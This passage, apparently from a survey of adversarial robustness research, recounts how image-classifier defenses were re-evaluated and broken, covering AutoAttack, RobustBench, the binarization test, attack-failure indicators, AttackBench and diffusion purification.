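| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients over 20,000 small random changes |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% | Removed unstable steps from the loss |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their predictions | 48% | 0% | Took larger and more steps, then added another attack |
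| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | Blends the input with random other images | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged gradients over the random blends |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Adds a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | Targeted one class and its detector at a time |

The ensemble-diversity result came mostly from running a standard attack properly. The defenders had used ten steps of size ε/10, so an attack starting at the original image could reach the edge of the permitted range only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps cut it to 10%. The check that doubling the number of steps doesn't lower accuracy further would have revealed this problem.

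### Breaking a generative classifier

One of the most complicated defenses asked which class could best have produced an image. For each class k, it encoded the image as a short random code η, then decoded η into a reconstructed image x* and a predicted label y*. It gave the class a score of

scoreₖ = −‖x − x*‖² − CE(y*, k) + log p(η) − log q(η)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the decoded label disagrees with class k. The last two terms compare the code's overall probability, p, with its probability under the encoder for class k, q. The defense combined the scores from ten random codes per class, chose the class with the highest result, and then rejected images whose pattern of class probabilities looked unusual. In the original evaluation, attacks on the whole defense at once could not bring accuracy to zero, even with very large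 changes.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried more attack steps, which didn't help. They then tried random changes with many restarts, and accuracy on MNIST dropped below 50% after a few thousand tries. This worked because the model's scores varied so much from run to run that it misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model made a mistake.

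To find adversarial examples that worked reliably, they compared the four terms for the correct class with those for other classes and found that only the cross-entropy term differed much. They therefore dropped the other three terms from the attack and maximized the cross-entropy term for the correct class, drawing 100 codes instead of ten to steady the gradient. The attack reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

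The detector still caught 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 20% of those on MNIST. Adding the detector's own statistic to the loss made the search slow and unsuccessful. A simpler goal worked better. On CIFAR-10, the defense did not read pixels directly but the features Φ(x) that an ordinary, previously trained network extracted from them. The attacker could pick a natural image xₜ of another class and minimize

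‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²

If the altered image x′ has nearly the same features as a natural image, everything the defense computes from those features is nearly the same too, including the detector's statistic. An attack based on this succeeded every time without using the encoder, the decoders or any of the four score terms.

### Breaking an error-correcting ensemble

A second defense used an idea from data transmission, where extra bits allow a receiver to correct errors. Each class had a codeword of zeros and ones, and a separate network predicted each bit. The defense assigned an image to the class whose codeword was closest to the predicted bits. An attacker would supposedly have to flip several bits at once, and a change that fooled one network might not fool the others because each had learned a different task.

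The defense's published results showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey. The original paper cited the steep drop in accuracy as ε grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite from the same results, because accuracy at ε = 0.5 should be no better than guessing.

They found the cause in the code. Each network's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Each operation is harmless in exact arithmetic, but together they can lose or distort the gradient at a computer's limited precision.

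Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's, which directly compares the leading classes' logits. Accuracy fell below 20%. They also targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each search from five different starting points, and kept any adversarial example found, even if the search later moved past it. Accuracy then fell below 5%, compared with the published 57%.

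Neither attack reproduced the full complexity of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent and adding something only when a simpler attack fails, because each addition can introduce errors. They also ask for a consistent loss, meaning that a higher value always brings the attacker closer to success. The original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training violated this rule. The defense checked each image only with the detector for the predicted class, but the attack tried to fool the detectors for all ten classes. Even a perfect search would have worked partly on fooling nine detectors that did not affect the result.

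### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defense. AutoAttack removes that step by running four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
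- **APGD-DLR** searches in the same way with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that moves an image into a wrong class, again trying nine classes.
- **Square Attack** tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the model's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, which are deliberately unlike one another.

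APGD addresses a common fault in PGD, a badly chosen step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. It checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step and returns to the best image so far, which narrows the search.

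The new loss addresses the vanishing gradients that had protected defensive distillation. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids the softmax, which causes them when a network's logits are very large:

DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the correct class first, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If the attack raises the second logit to 9, the loss rises to −0.125, and it becomes positive once the model's answer is wrong. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Carlini and Wagner's loss also compares logits directly, but it has no such denominator, so it changes with their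 scale.

The version in AutoAttack replaces the closest rival with a chosen target class t:

− ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

Including the fourth-largest logit, z_π4, keeps the loss from becoming constant for some targets. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while the DLR attack reduced it to 41.16%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and got a lower accuracy than the published one for 48 of them. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than the papers had reported in nine tests of randomized defenses, where it averaged gradients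 over random draws.

No single attack would have been enough. The DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, but each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on at least one model. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest on nearly every model, even though it has no access to gradients.

### Which claims survived

The re-run separated defenses that had been slightly overrated from those that had depended on weak tests.

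| Defense | Dataset | Published accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 26.93% |
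| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Network trained for certification | MNIST | 96.38% | 93.96% |

Standard adversarial training lost about three points, as did TRADES, a variant whose loss has separate terms for clean accuracy and robustness. Two other methods also described as adversarial training lost 24 and 40 points, so the name does not guarantee a small drop. For the bilateral network in the table, the cross-entropy attack alone left 69.62% accuracy, which is higher than the published figure, while the DLR attack left 29.73%, so a test based only on cross-entropy would have missed most of the weakness.

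Several of the thirteen defenses had their best reported results when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that mixup inference scored 43.9% in this combination, barely above the 42.5% of the adversarially trained model alone. Adding k-winners-take-all removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training gives on its own. A combined defense needs a strong attack during training as well as testing, as the earlier case of thermometer encoding had shown.

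AutoAttack reduced the certified network's accuracy to 93.96%, 2.4 points below its published accuracy under attack. This result is consistent with the network's guarantee, since its designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were safe at ε = 0.3. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. The network was also the most robust MNIST model in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein judged certified methods not yet competitive with adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but point out that a proof covers only the images checked.

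TRADES has a good record, but *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a later survey of robustness testing, cites a finding that the method can mask gradients under some training settings. If a method survives one re-run, that doesn't show that every network trained with it is robust.

### RobustBench

A single re-run goes out of date as new defenses appear. Croce and colleagues created the RobustBench leaderboard to test models with AutoAttack on an ongoing basis. Its maintainers test each submitted model themselves and mark an entry as unverified if they do not have the trained network.

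Croce and colleagues accept only models that suit the standard attacks. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same answer every time for the same input, and contain no optimization loop (a search run anew for each input). Rounding the input violates the first condition, and Defense-GAN's search for a replacement image violates the third. Croce and colleagues argue that defenses outside these limits often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test works well on all of them. They acknowledge that the limits bias their leaderboard and promise to lift them if reliable tests become available.

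A separate column lists the best known robust accuracy, including results from adaptive attacks, which anyone can submit. The maintainers also check whether a black-box attack beats the white-box ones, a warning sign from the 2019 list. AutoAttack issues a warning when the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved.

The k-winners-take-all model prompted this rule. The best gradient attack in AutoAttack left the model with 32.34% accuracy, and Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.44%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from AutoAttack's combined 18.50% to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues had reached almost zero on other networks with the same defense by averaging out the defense's jumps. AutoAttack correctly showed that the published 52.4% was far too high, but its own figure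 was still more than twice the result of a simple follow-up.

In 2026 RobustBench remains a common reference, though its growth has slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models across four RobustBench rankings, none newer than 2024. Croce and colleagues' project page lists the same three restrictions, with AutoAttack as the default test. The leading models still rely on adversarial training, now with larger networks and more training images.

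*VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracies on the leaderboard with those of undefended networks of the same or a similar design, which the leaderboard doesn't show. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ bound, robust models average 87.49% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points below their undefended counterparts. Many of these matches are approximate, but the gap is similar, at 7.9 points, when only exact matches are included.

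### Comparable tests or fitted ones

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of attacks can settle whether a defense works. They offer an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They therefore treat success against known attacks as only a sanity check and suggest moving such results to an appendix. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where their own attacks broke the defense completely. It also can't be applied directly to many other defenses, such as detectors that reject suspicious inputs.

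The strength of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it, so two defenses tested with different adaptive attacks can't be ranked fairly. Relying on volunteers for tests has not worked well either. Croce and colleagues point to RobustML, an earlier website that listed defenses alongside outside evaluations but ran no standard attack of its own. Too few people submitted evaluations for it to give an overall picture.

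The results from 2020 support using both fixed and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack improved on the original evaluation of nearly every model, including some whose authors had used adaptive attacks, so a good fixed test can outperform a careless adaptive one. Specialists who studied a defense closely could still do better than AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had presented only as a minimum test for new defenses. Croce and colleagues call AutoAttack and adaptive attacks "complementary to each other".

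Adapting an attack to each model can also be partly automated. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* describes a method that learns good starting directions for each model and drops images that are hard to attack. It found lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of the nearly 50 defended models tested, with about a tenth as many steps. Talluri cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. AutoAttack therefore misses some adversarial examples even on the models it was built to test, and it later failed badly on one ensemble defense.

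A high AutoAttack score deserves the most doubt when the defense adds a new component to an already robust network, as MeanSparse did. *VanillaBench*, which uses AutoAttack's figures, ranks MeanSparse first for robustness on CIFAR-10. The project's own table uses the best known figures and ranks it second, behind the model it was meant to improve.

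## 2021–2025: testing whether an attack works

Until 2020, researchers usually discredited each evaluation by building a stronger attack that broke the defense. From 2021, they also developed ways to test the attack itself. An attack that fails on a model known to have adversarial examples is too weak to support a robustness claim.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compared a defense paper to a mathematical proof, since each is an argument that something is impossible. A reader who finds an error in a proof has refuted the proof without disproving the theorem. Similarly, they argued, a critic who shows that an evaluation's attack could not have found adversarial examples has refuted the evaluation, even if the defense might still work. Readers should assume that a defense is not robust until there is good evidence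 otherwise.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which they call the binarization test, treats a classifier as two parts. The feature extractor consists of every layer except the last and turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer turns the features into logits. The evaluator keeps the feature extractor and replaces the last layer, following these steps for each test image x:

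1. Draw 999 random images from inside the perturbation bound around x, and one image from its edge. In the edge image, every pixel value has moved up or down by the full ε.
2. Run x and all these images through the feature extractor.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must assign x and the inner images to class 0 and the edge image to class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this x.
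4. Attach the new layer to the feature extractor. The edge image is now an adversarial example for x, because it lies within the bound and gets a different label.
5. Run the original attack on this new network, and record whether it finds any image within the bound that the network assigns to class 1.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. A perfect attack scores 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They used 512 CIFAR-10 images and, for a few defenses, changed the numbers of inner and edge images.

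The test keeps the feature extractor because many defenses work there. If a defense rounds values or adds randomness before the last layer, the attack faces the same rounding or randomness in the test. The evaluator also rescales the new layer so that its logits cover about the same range as the original ones, since very large or small logits alone can make a weak attack fail.

The test also has to be hard enough. If a large part of the permitted range belongs to class 1, even random guessing will succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore ran a second attack that tries 400 random images from that range. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the real attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that success rate fails the test, and if it does reach it but random guessing does nearly as well, the result is also evidence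 of a poor attack.

The main way to make the test harder is to move the new layer's decision boundary closer to the planted image, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on a defense where the original PGD attack had left 32.32% robust accuracy, AutoAttack's APGD 8.16%, and its FAB attack 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks' test scores fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

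### Adding a detector

A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the evaluator plants an edge image that the detector does not flag, and the attack must find an unflagged image of class 1. But the detector was built for a different classification task and may flag almost nothing in this test, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass.

An attack must also pass the inverted version, which closes this gap. The evaluator plants an image that the detector does flag and reverses the detector's decision, so the attack succeeds only if it finds a flagged image.

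### Thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, three of which used detectors. Other researchers had already broken eleven of the thirteen. The original attacks failed the test for eleven defenses, including the two that nobody had yet broken.

One of those two had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its original attack scored only 0.04 in the test, missing the planted weakness on 96% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues then found an error in the evaluation code. The network used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread. These statistics should stay fixed once a network is finished, but the code let them change during the attack, which also changed the model's behavior. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 1.0 and reduced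 the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

The other unbroken defense was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack did not account for the detector and scored 0.26 in the regular test and 0.63 in the inverted test. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that fools the classifier while matching the features of a natural image, much like the attack that broke the generative classifier in 2020. The new attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

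In both cases, a low score pointed to a real flaw. According to the abstract, the stronger attacks that broke the eleven failing defenses pass the test, but the detailed results show that only seven did. The other four scored below 0.95. Two were standard components of AutoAttack that nobody had adapted to the defense. A third had broken mixup inference, and Tramèr and colleagues had already written that a better attack on that defense was possible. An attack can therefore refute a robustness claim and still be too weak to measure how much robustness remains.

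A stronger attack had weakened every defense in the sample. The experiment therefore shows that the test catches many bad evaluations, but it provides little evidence of how often the test would reject a careful evaluation of a defense that works.

### Bugs that the test misses

Two flawed evaluations passed. One tested an ensemble of networks that calculate at different levels of numerical precision. The attack code worked, but the defenders had set it to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label. The two labels are usually the same, but when the model had misclassified an image from the start, the attack could push it back to the correct label, and the evaluation would count that image as robust.

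The test can't reveal this mistake because the new two-class network always classifies the original image correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare their test to a unit test in software, which checks one component on its own. The ensemble's evaluation had an integration bug, in which a working component receives the wrong input from the rest of the program. Finding such bugs requires checking the whole evaluation, including which images and labels it passes to the attack.

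The other flawed evaluation that passed the test was for feature-scattering adversarial training, one of the defenses that AutoAttack had weakened. The test was too easy, because random guessing still succeeded on more than 75% of the images after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner images to 9,999. They suspect that many more inner images would have made the test hard enough.

The test also assumes a particular kind of last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to the error-correcting ensemble by training a new set of two-way classifiers, but they expect that some designs, such as classifiers built from generative models, may not allow a similar change. On their project page, they advise defenders to develop tests that suit their own claims.

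### Six indicators of failure

A low test score shows that an attack is weak but not why. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) had already proposed monitoring the attack as it runs to find the cause. Each of their six indicators detects one type of failure and comes with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Use BPDA |
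| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply between almost identical images | Use EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that doesn't work | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute model but not the actual defense | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
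| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a bound | Change the loss |

The first two indicators detect forms of gradient masking. To measure instability, the evaluator computes the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points very close to it:

V = min( (1/s) · Σᵢ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

Pintor and colleagues used 100 points and set the threshold at 10%. The average V was about 0.41 for a k-winners-take-all network, 1.0 for a defense that randomly transforms images, and at most about 0.03 for the other models, so any threshold between 10% and 30% would have led to the same verdicts.

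To detect incomplete optimization, the evaluator tracks the best loss found so far and calculates what share of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. Suppose the best loss rises from 1.0 to 4.0 during the attack and was 3.4 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps then account for 0.6 of the 3.0 gained, or 20%, which is above the 1% threshold. An attack with only ten steps, like the one used to test the ensemble-diversity defense, will trigger this indicator if it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole run.

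Pintor and colleagues discovered silent success in the PGD code of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. When they reproduced the original attack on the random transformations, this happened on 33% of the images. They recommend re-evaluating every defense tested with this code.

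The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, since an attack without useful gradients would waste time. After the run, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images after each repair. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators explains why, the evaluator removes the bound as a last step.

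Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defenses whose evaluations they expected to be flawed, using 100 images for each. The table shows five of the results.

| Defense | Robust accuracy, original attack | After repair | Main problems detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization |
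| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimization |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained attack failure |

PGD triggered no indicators on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy. After the repairs to the k-winners-take-all attack, two indicators remained active on some images, a sign that the measured accuracy of 9% was still too high. This agrees with the near-zero accuracy in Tramèr and colleagues' earlier test.

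Nobody had previously broken deep neural rejection, a detector that several of Pintor's co-authors had helped develop. Testing it also exposed a weakness in the AutoAttack component that uses the DLR loss. The attack reduced the detector's accuracy to 2% with the usual cross-entropy loss, but only to 20% with the DLR loss. The detector gave nearly equal scores to every class for unfamiliar images, so the denominator in the DLR loss became extremely small and the loss stopped guiding the search. Against defensive distillation, the DLR loss worked better, reducing accuracy to 0% while cross-entropy left it at 99%.

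Pintor and colleagues also ran these two attacks on six newer models, most of them from RobustBench. They called all six evaluations unreliable because, on every model, the attacks failed on at least two of ten images even with no bound on the perturbation. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the failures show that the search can get stuck far from the original image, but not how many adversarial examples it missed within the bound.

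The last two repairs in the table of indicators also need human judgment, because someone has to work out which loss or substitute model suits the defense. An attack that triggers no indicator may still miss adversarial examples. Pintor and colleagues make the same comparison with software testing, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### AttackBench

An evaluator also has to choose an attack and an implementation of it. Papers on new attacks had compared them on different models, with different amounts of computation. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, but left some of the weaker implementations out of the ImageNet tests.

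The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. A typical attack uses one of each per step, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the queries and, once the attack reaches the limit, returns correct predictions and zero gradients so that the attack can make no further progress. The attack code stays unchanged.

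The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found at any point. This makes the comparison fairer, but it hides the silent-success bug, so the same attack code may do worse outside the benchmark.

Cinà and colleagues wanted a score that covers all perturbation bounds at once. For each attack, they plot the model's robust accuracy against ε and measure the area A under the curve from 0 to ε₀. A stronger attack brings accuracy down sooner and leaves a smaller area. They then compare it with a combined attack, which takes the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image. Its area is A*, and ε₀ is the smallest bound at which it brings accuracy to zero. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, the attack's local optimality is

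ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds leaves an area of ρ · ε₀. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 pixel levels, so this area is 9. If the combined attack leaves an area of 2 and the attack being scored leaves 3.4, the scored attack's local optimality is (9 − 3.4)/(9 − 2) = 0.8. An attack that matches the combined one on every image scores 1. An attack's global optimality is its average score over several models.

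The combined attack takes the best results from the attacks tried, so if all of them miss the same adversarial examples, an attack can score 1 and still overestimate the model's robustness. Scores can also fall when someone adds a stronger attack to the benchmark. These limitations matter most for unusual defenses, because Cinà and colleagues ran general-purpose attacks, mostly with default settings, and did not design new ones for particular models.

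No attack reached a global optimality of 100%. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, two versions of APGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. In the conference version of AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues recommend testing new defenses against attacks other than the ones researchers normally use. Members of the AttackBench team developed some of the top-ranked attacks and the AdvLib library, which often did well. The benchmark is public, so others can check the rankings.

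### The same attack in different code

The choice of code sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, where the size of a change is the sum of all pixel changes, the original code for APGD had a global optimality of 90.9%, while the version in ART had 26%. Attack success rate is a separate measure, and with no limit on the size of the change, the ART version still fooled the models on 98.8% of images, but it needed much larger changes.

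The main difference was the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original code. APGD works at a fixed bound, so the benchmark runs it repeatedly at different bounds to find the smallest change that works. The extra starts used up the queries before the ART version could try smaller bounds. Restarts normally make an attack more thorough, so the low score partly reflects the query limit. Under the ℓ∞ norm the gap was smaller, at 97.5% against 77.5%.

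A reimplementation of an attack can outperform the original code. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% under the ℓ∞ norm, while the AdvLib version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR. A paper that reports only "we ran APGD" therefore omits information that can change the result substantially.

Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors in attack code, including three that cause crashes. The original code of one attack crashes unless all its starting images fool the model. DeepFool in Torchattacks can crash on certain class labels, and one attack in Foolbox crashes while projecting an image back into the permitted range. Poor default settings are harder to notice than crashes because the attack still returns a plausible number.

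In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to check attack code carefully before relying on it. A product certificate based on a weak attack may be worthless, which particularly concerns them because the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

### How much a pass proves

Suppose an attack scores 1.0 on the binarization test, triggers none of the six indicators and ranks near the top of AttackBench, but a defended model still classifies 60% of images correctly under it. The evaluator then has good reason to believe that the attack can work through the model's feature extractor and that it did not stop too early. This rules out many of the errors behind earlier false claims.

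Passing the test doesn't show that the 60% are robust. The planted example belongs to a simpler two-class problem, and the real model's adversarial examples may be harder to reach. An attack designed for the defense could still find them, so 60% remains an upper bound. A failed test is more conclusive about the evaluation, but showing that the defense is weak still requires finding the adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for the two defenses that had not yet been broken. Researchers later used the binarization test in a dispute over an ensemble defense.

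## 2022–2026: diffusion purification re-evaluated with corrected gradients

RobustBench excludes random defenses, including diffusion purification. With no standard test, researchers built their own, and several of those tests contained errors. The best-known diffusion purification defense is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022 with a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at the usual bound of 8/255. Later re-evaluations lowered that figure to 56%, 47% and 17%. Some of these differences come from better gradients, and others from a change in what counts as a successful attack.

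### How diffusion purification works

Like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, diffusion purification cleans an image with a generative model before an ordinary classifier labels it. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes the input x with noise:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Each value in z is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and α sets how much of the image remains. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.9. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the largest change the attacker may make. The diffusion model removes the noise in 100 small steps. DiffPure's designers expected the noise to mask the attacker's changes and the denoising to restore a natural image. Because the defense draws new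 noise each time, the classifier can give the same image different labels on different tries.

GDMP, another purifier from 2022, also pulls the image back towards the original input at every step, a technique called guidance, so it can add more noise without losing the image's subject. On CIFAR-10 it runs four rounds of 36 steps each.

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the whole process. To compute a gradient, a program normally stores every layer's intermediate results until it has worked back to the input. For DiffPure, that means storing results from 100 passes through a large network, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Many evaluators therefore used BPDA with the identity as the substitute. That works fairly well for JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that diffusion purifiers make large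 structured changes even to clean images, so the substitute gradient does not match what the purifier does.

### A shortened process

Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and so needs little memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, pointed out that the method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This shorter process fits in memory, so the attacker can compute its gradient directly, use it to build the adversarial image, and then test the image on the full defense.

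Lee and Kim ran PGD with EOT for 200 steps, with 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. They also tested SODEF, a different kind of purifier whose exact gradient they could compute. Its robust accuracy was 57.76% with the adjoint method and 49.28% with the exact gradient, which is lower than the 53.69% the same classifier reached without SODEF.

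AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim therefore recommended PGD with EOT, using direct gradients through the full defense, or through the surrogate if there isn't enough memory.

### Exact gradients and randomness

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, computed the gradient through all of DiffPure's steps using gradient checkpointing. The program stores only the image after each denoising step, which takes very little memory. During the backward pass, it works from the last step to the first, recomputing each step from the stored image, calculating its gradient and then discarding the intermediate results. The method requires about one extra forward pass and gives the exact gradient if every recomputed step matches the original.

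With 20 PGD steps and 10 random draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 55.96% and GDMP's was 40.97%. DiffPure's figure is nine points higher than Lee and Kim's, although an exact gradient should be at least as useful to an attacker as an approximate one. Most of the gap comes from the number of steps and draws. When Liu and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws, as Lee and Kim had, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.93%. The two teams also used different test images. *ADBM* (2024), which also combined exact gradients with many random draws, reports 45.83% for DiffPure.

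Liu and colleagues also found a bug in the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models. Its code treated an image as adversarial if the model misclassified it once, so AutoAttack could keep an image that had fooled the model by chance and discard one that fooled it more often. They changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score dropped from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the PGD result.

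To test how much of the robustness came from randomness, researchers gave the attacker the exact noise that the defense would draw. The robust accuracy of a DiffPure variant with a smaller diffusion network fell from 47.27% to 16.80%. Revealing only the noise from the first stage made little difference (45.41%), while revealing only the noise from the denoising steps reduced accuracy to 35.25%. They concluded that the defense is weak at removing adversarial changes and resists attacks mainly because the attacker cannot predict its noise. An attacker would rarely know the noise in practice, so the 16.80% helps explain how the defense works but doesn't replace its robust accuracy under the usual threat model.

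### Trying the same image again

Randomness also helps an attacker who can submit an image more than once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls this resubmission risk. If each purification of an image leads to a wrong label with probability p, the image survives M submissions with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. With p = 0.2, an image has an 80% chance of passing a single test but only about an 11% chance of surviving ten submissions. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of robustness to M submissions requires at least M purifications. In their tests of DiffPure, 46.3% of images failed on some purifications and not on others, and testing each image once overstated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points.

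They therefore tested each image with N random purifications and counted it as robust only if all N gave the correct label. For S test images, this worst-case robustness is

Worst-case = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if purification i of image j leads to a wrong label and 0 otherwise. They usually set N to 10, as in a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts.

The rule lowers scores even without an attack. DiffPure correctly classified 90.98% of unaltered images on average, but only 76.56% were classified correctly in all ten purifications. A worst-case figure therefore shouldn't be compared with ordinary clean accuracy.

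Wang and colleagues also doubted that averaging gradients over purifications works well. If one change to an image would fool half of the purifications and the opposite change would fool the rest, the two gradients would cancel. Their attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives those more weight. To save time, it averages the classifier's gradients first and sends the result back through a single representative purification. At half the usual bound, ε = 4/255, this attack left DiffPure with 35.16% worst-case robustness, compared with 41.02% for ordinary PGD. It nearly reached its best result after 26 steps, while PGD needed more than 100.

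### Five gradient problems

In *DiffBreak*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argued that nearly all of these tests had used faulty gradients. They identified five problems and wrote a module, DiffGrad, to correct them.

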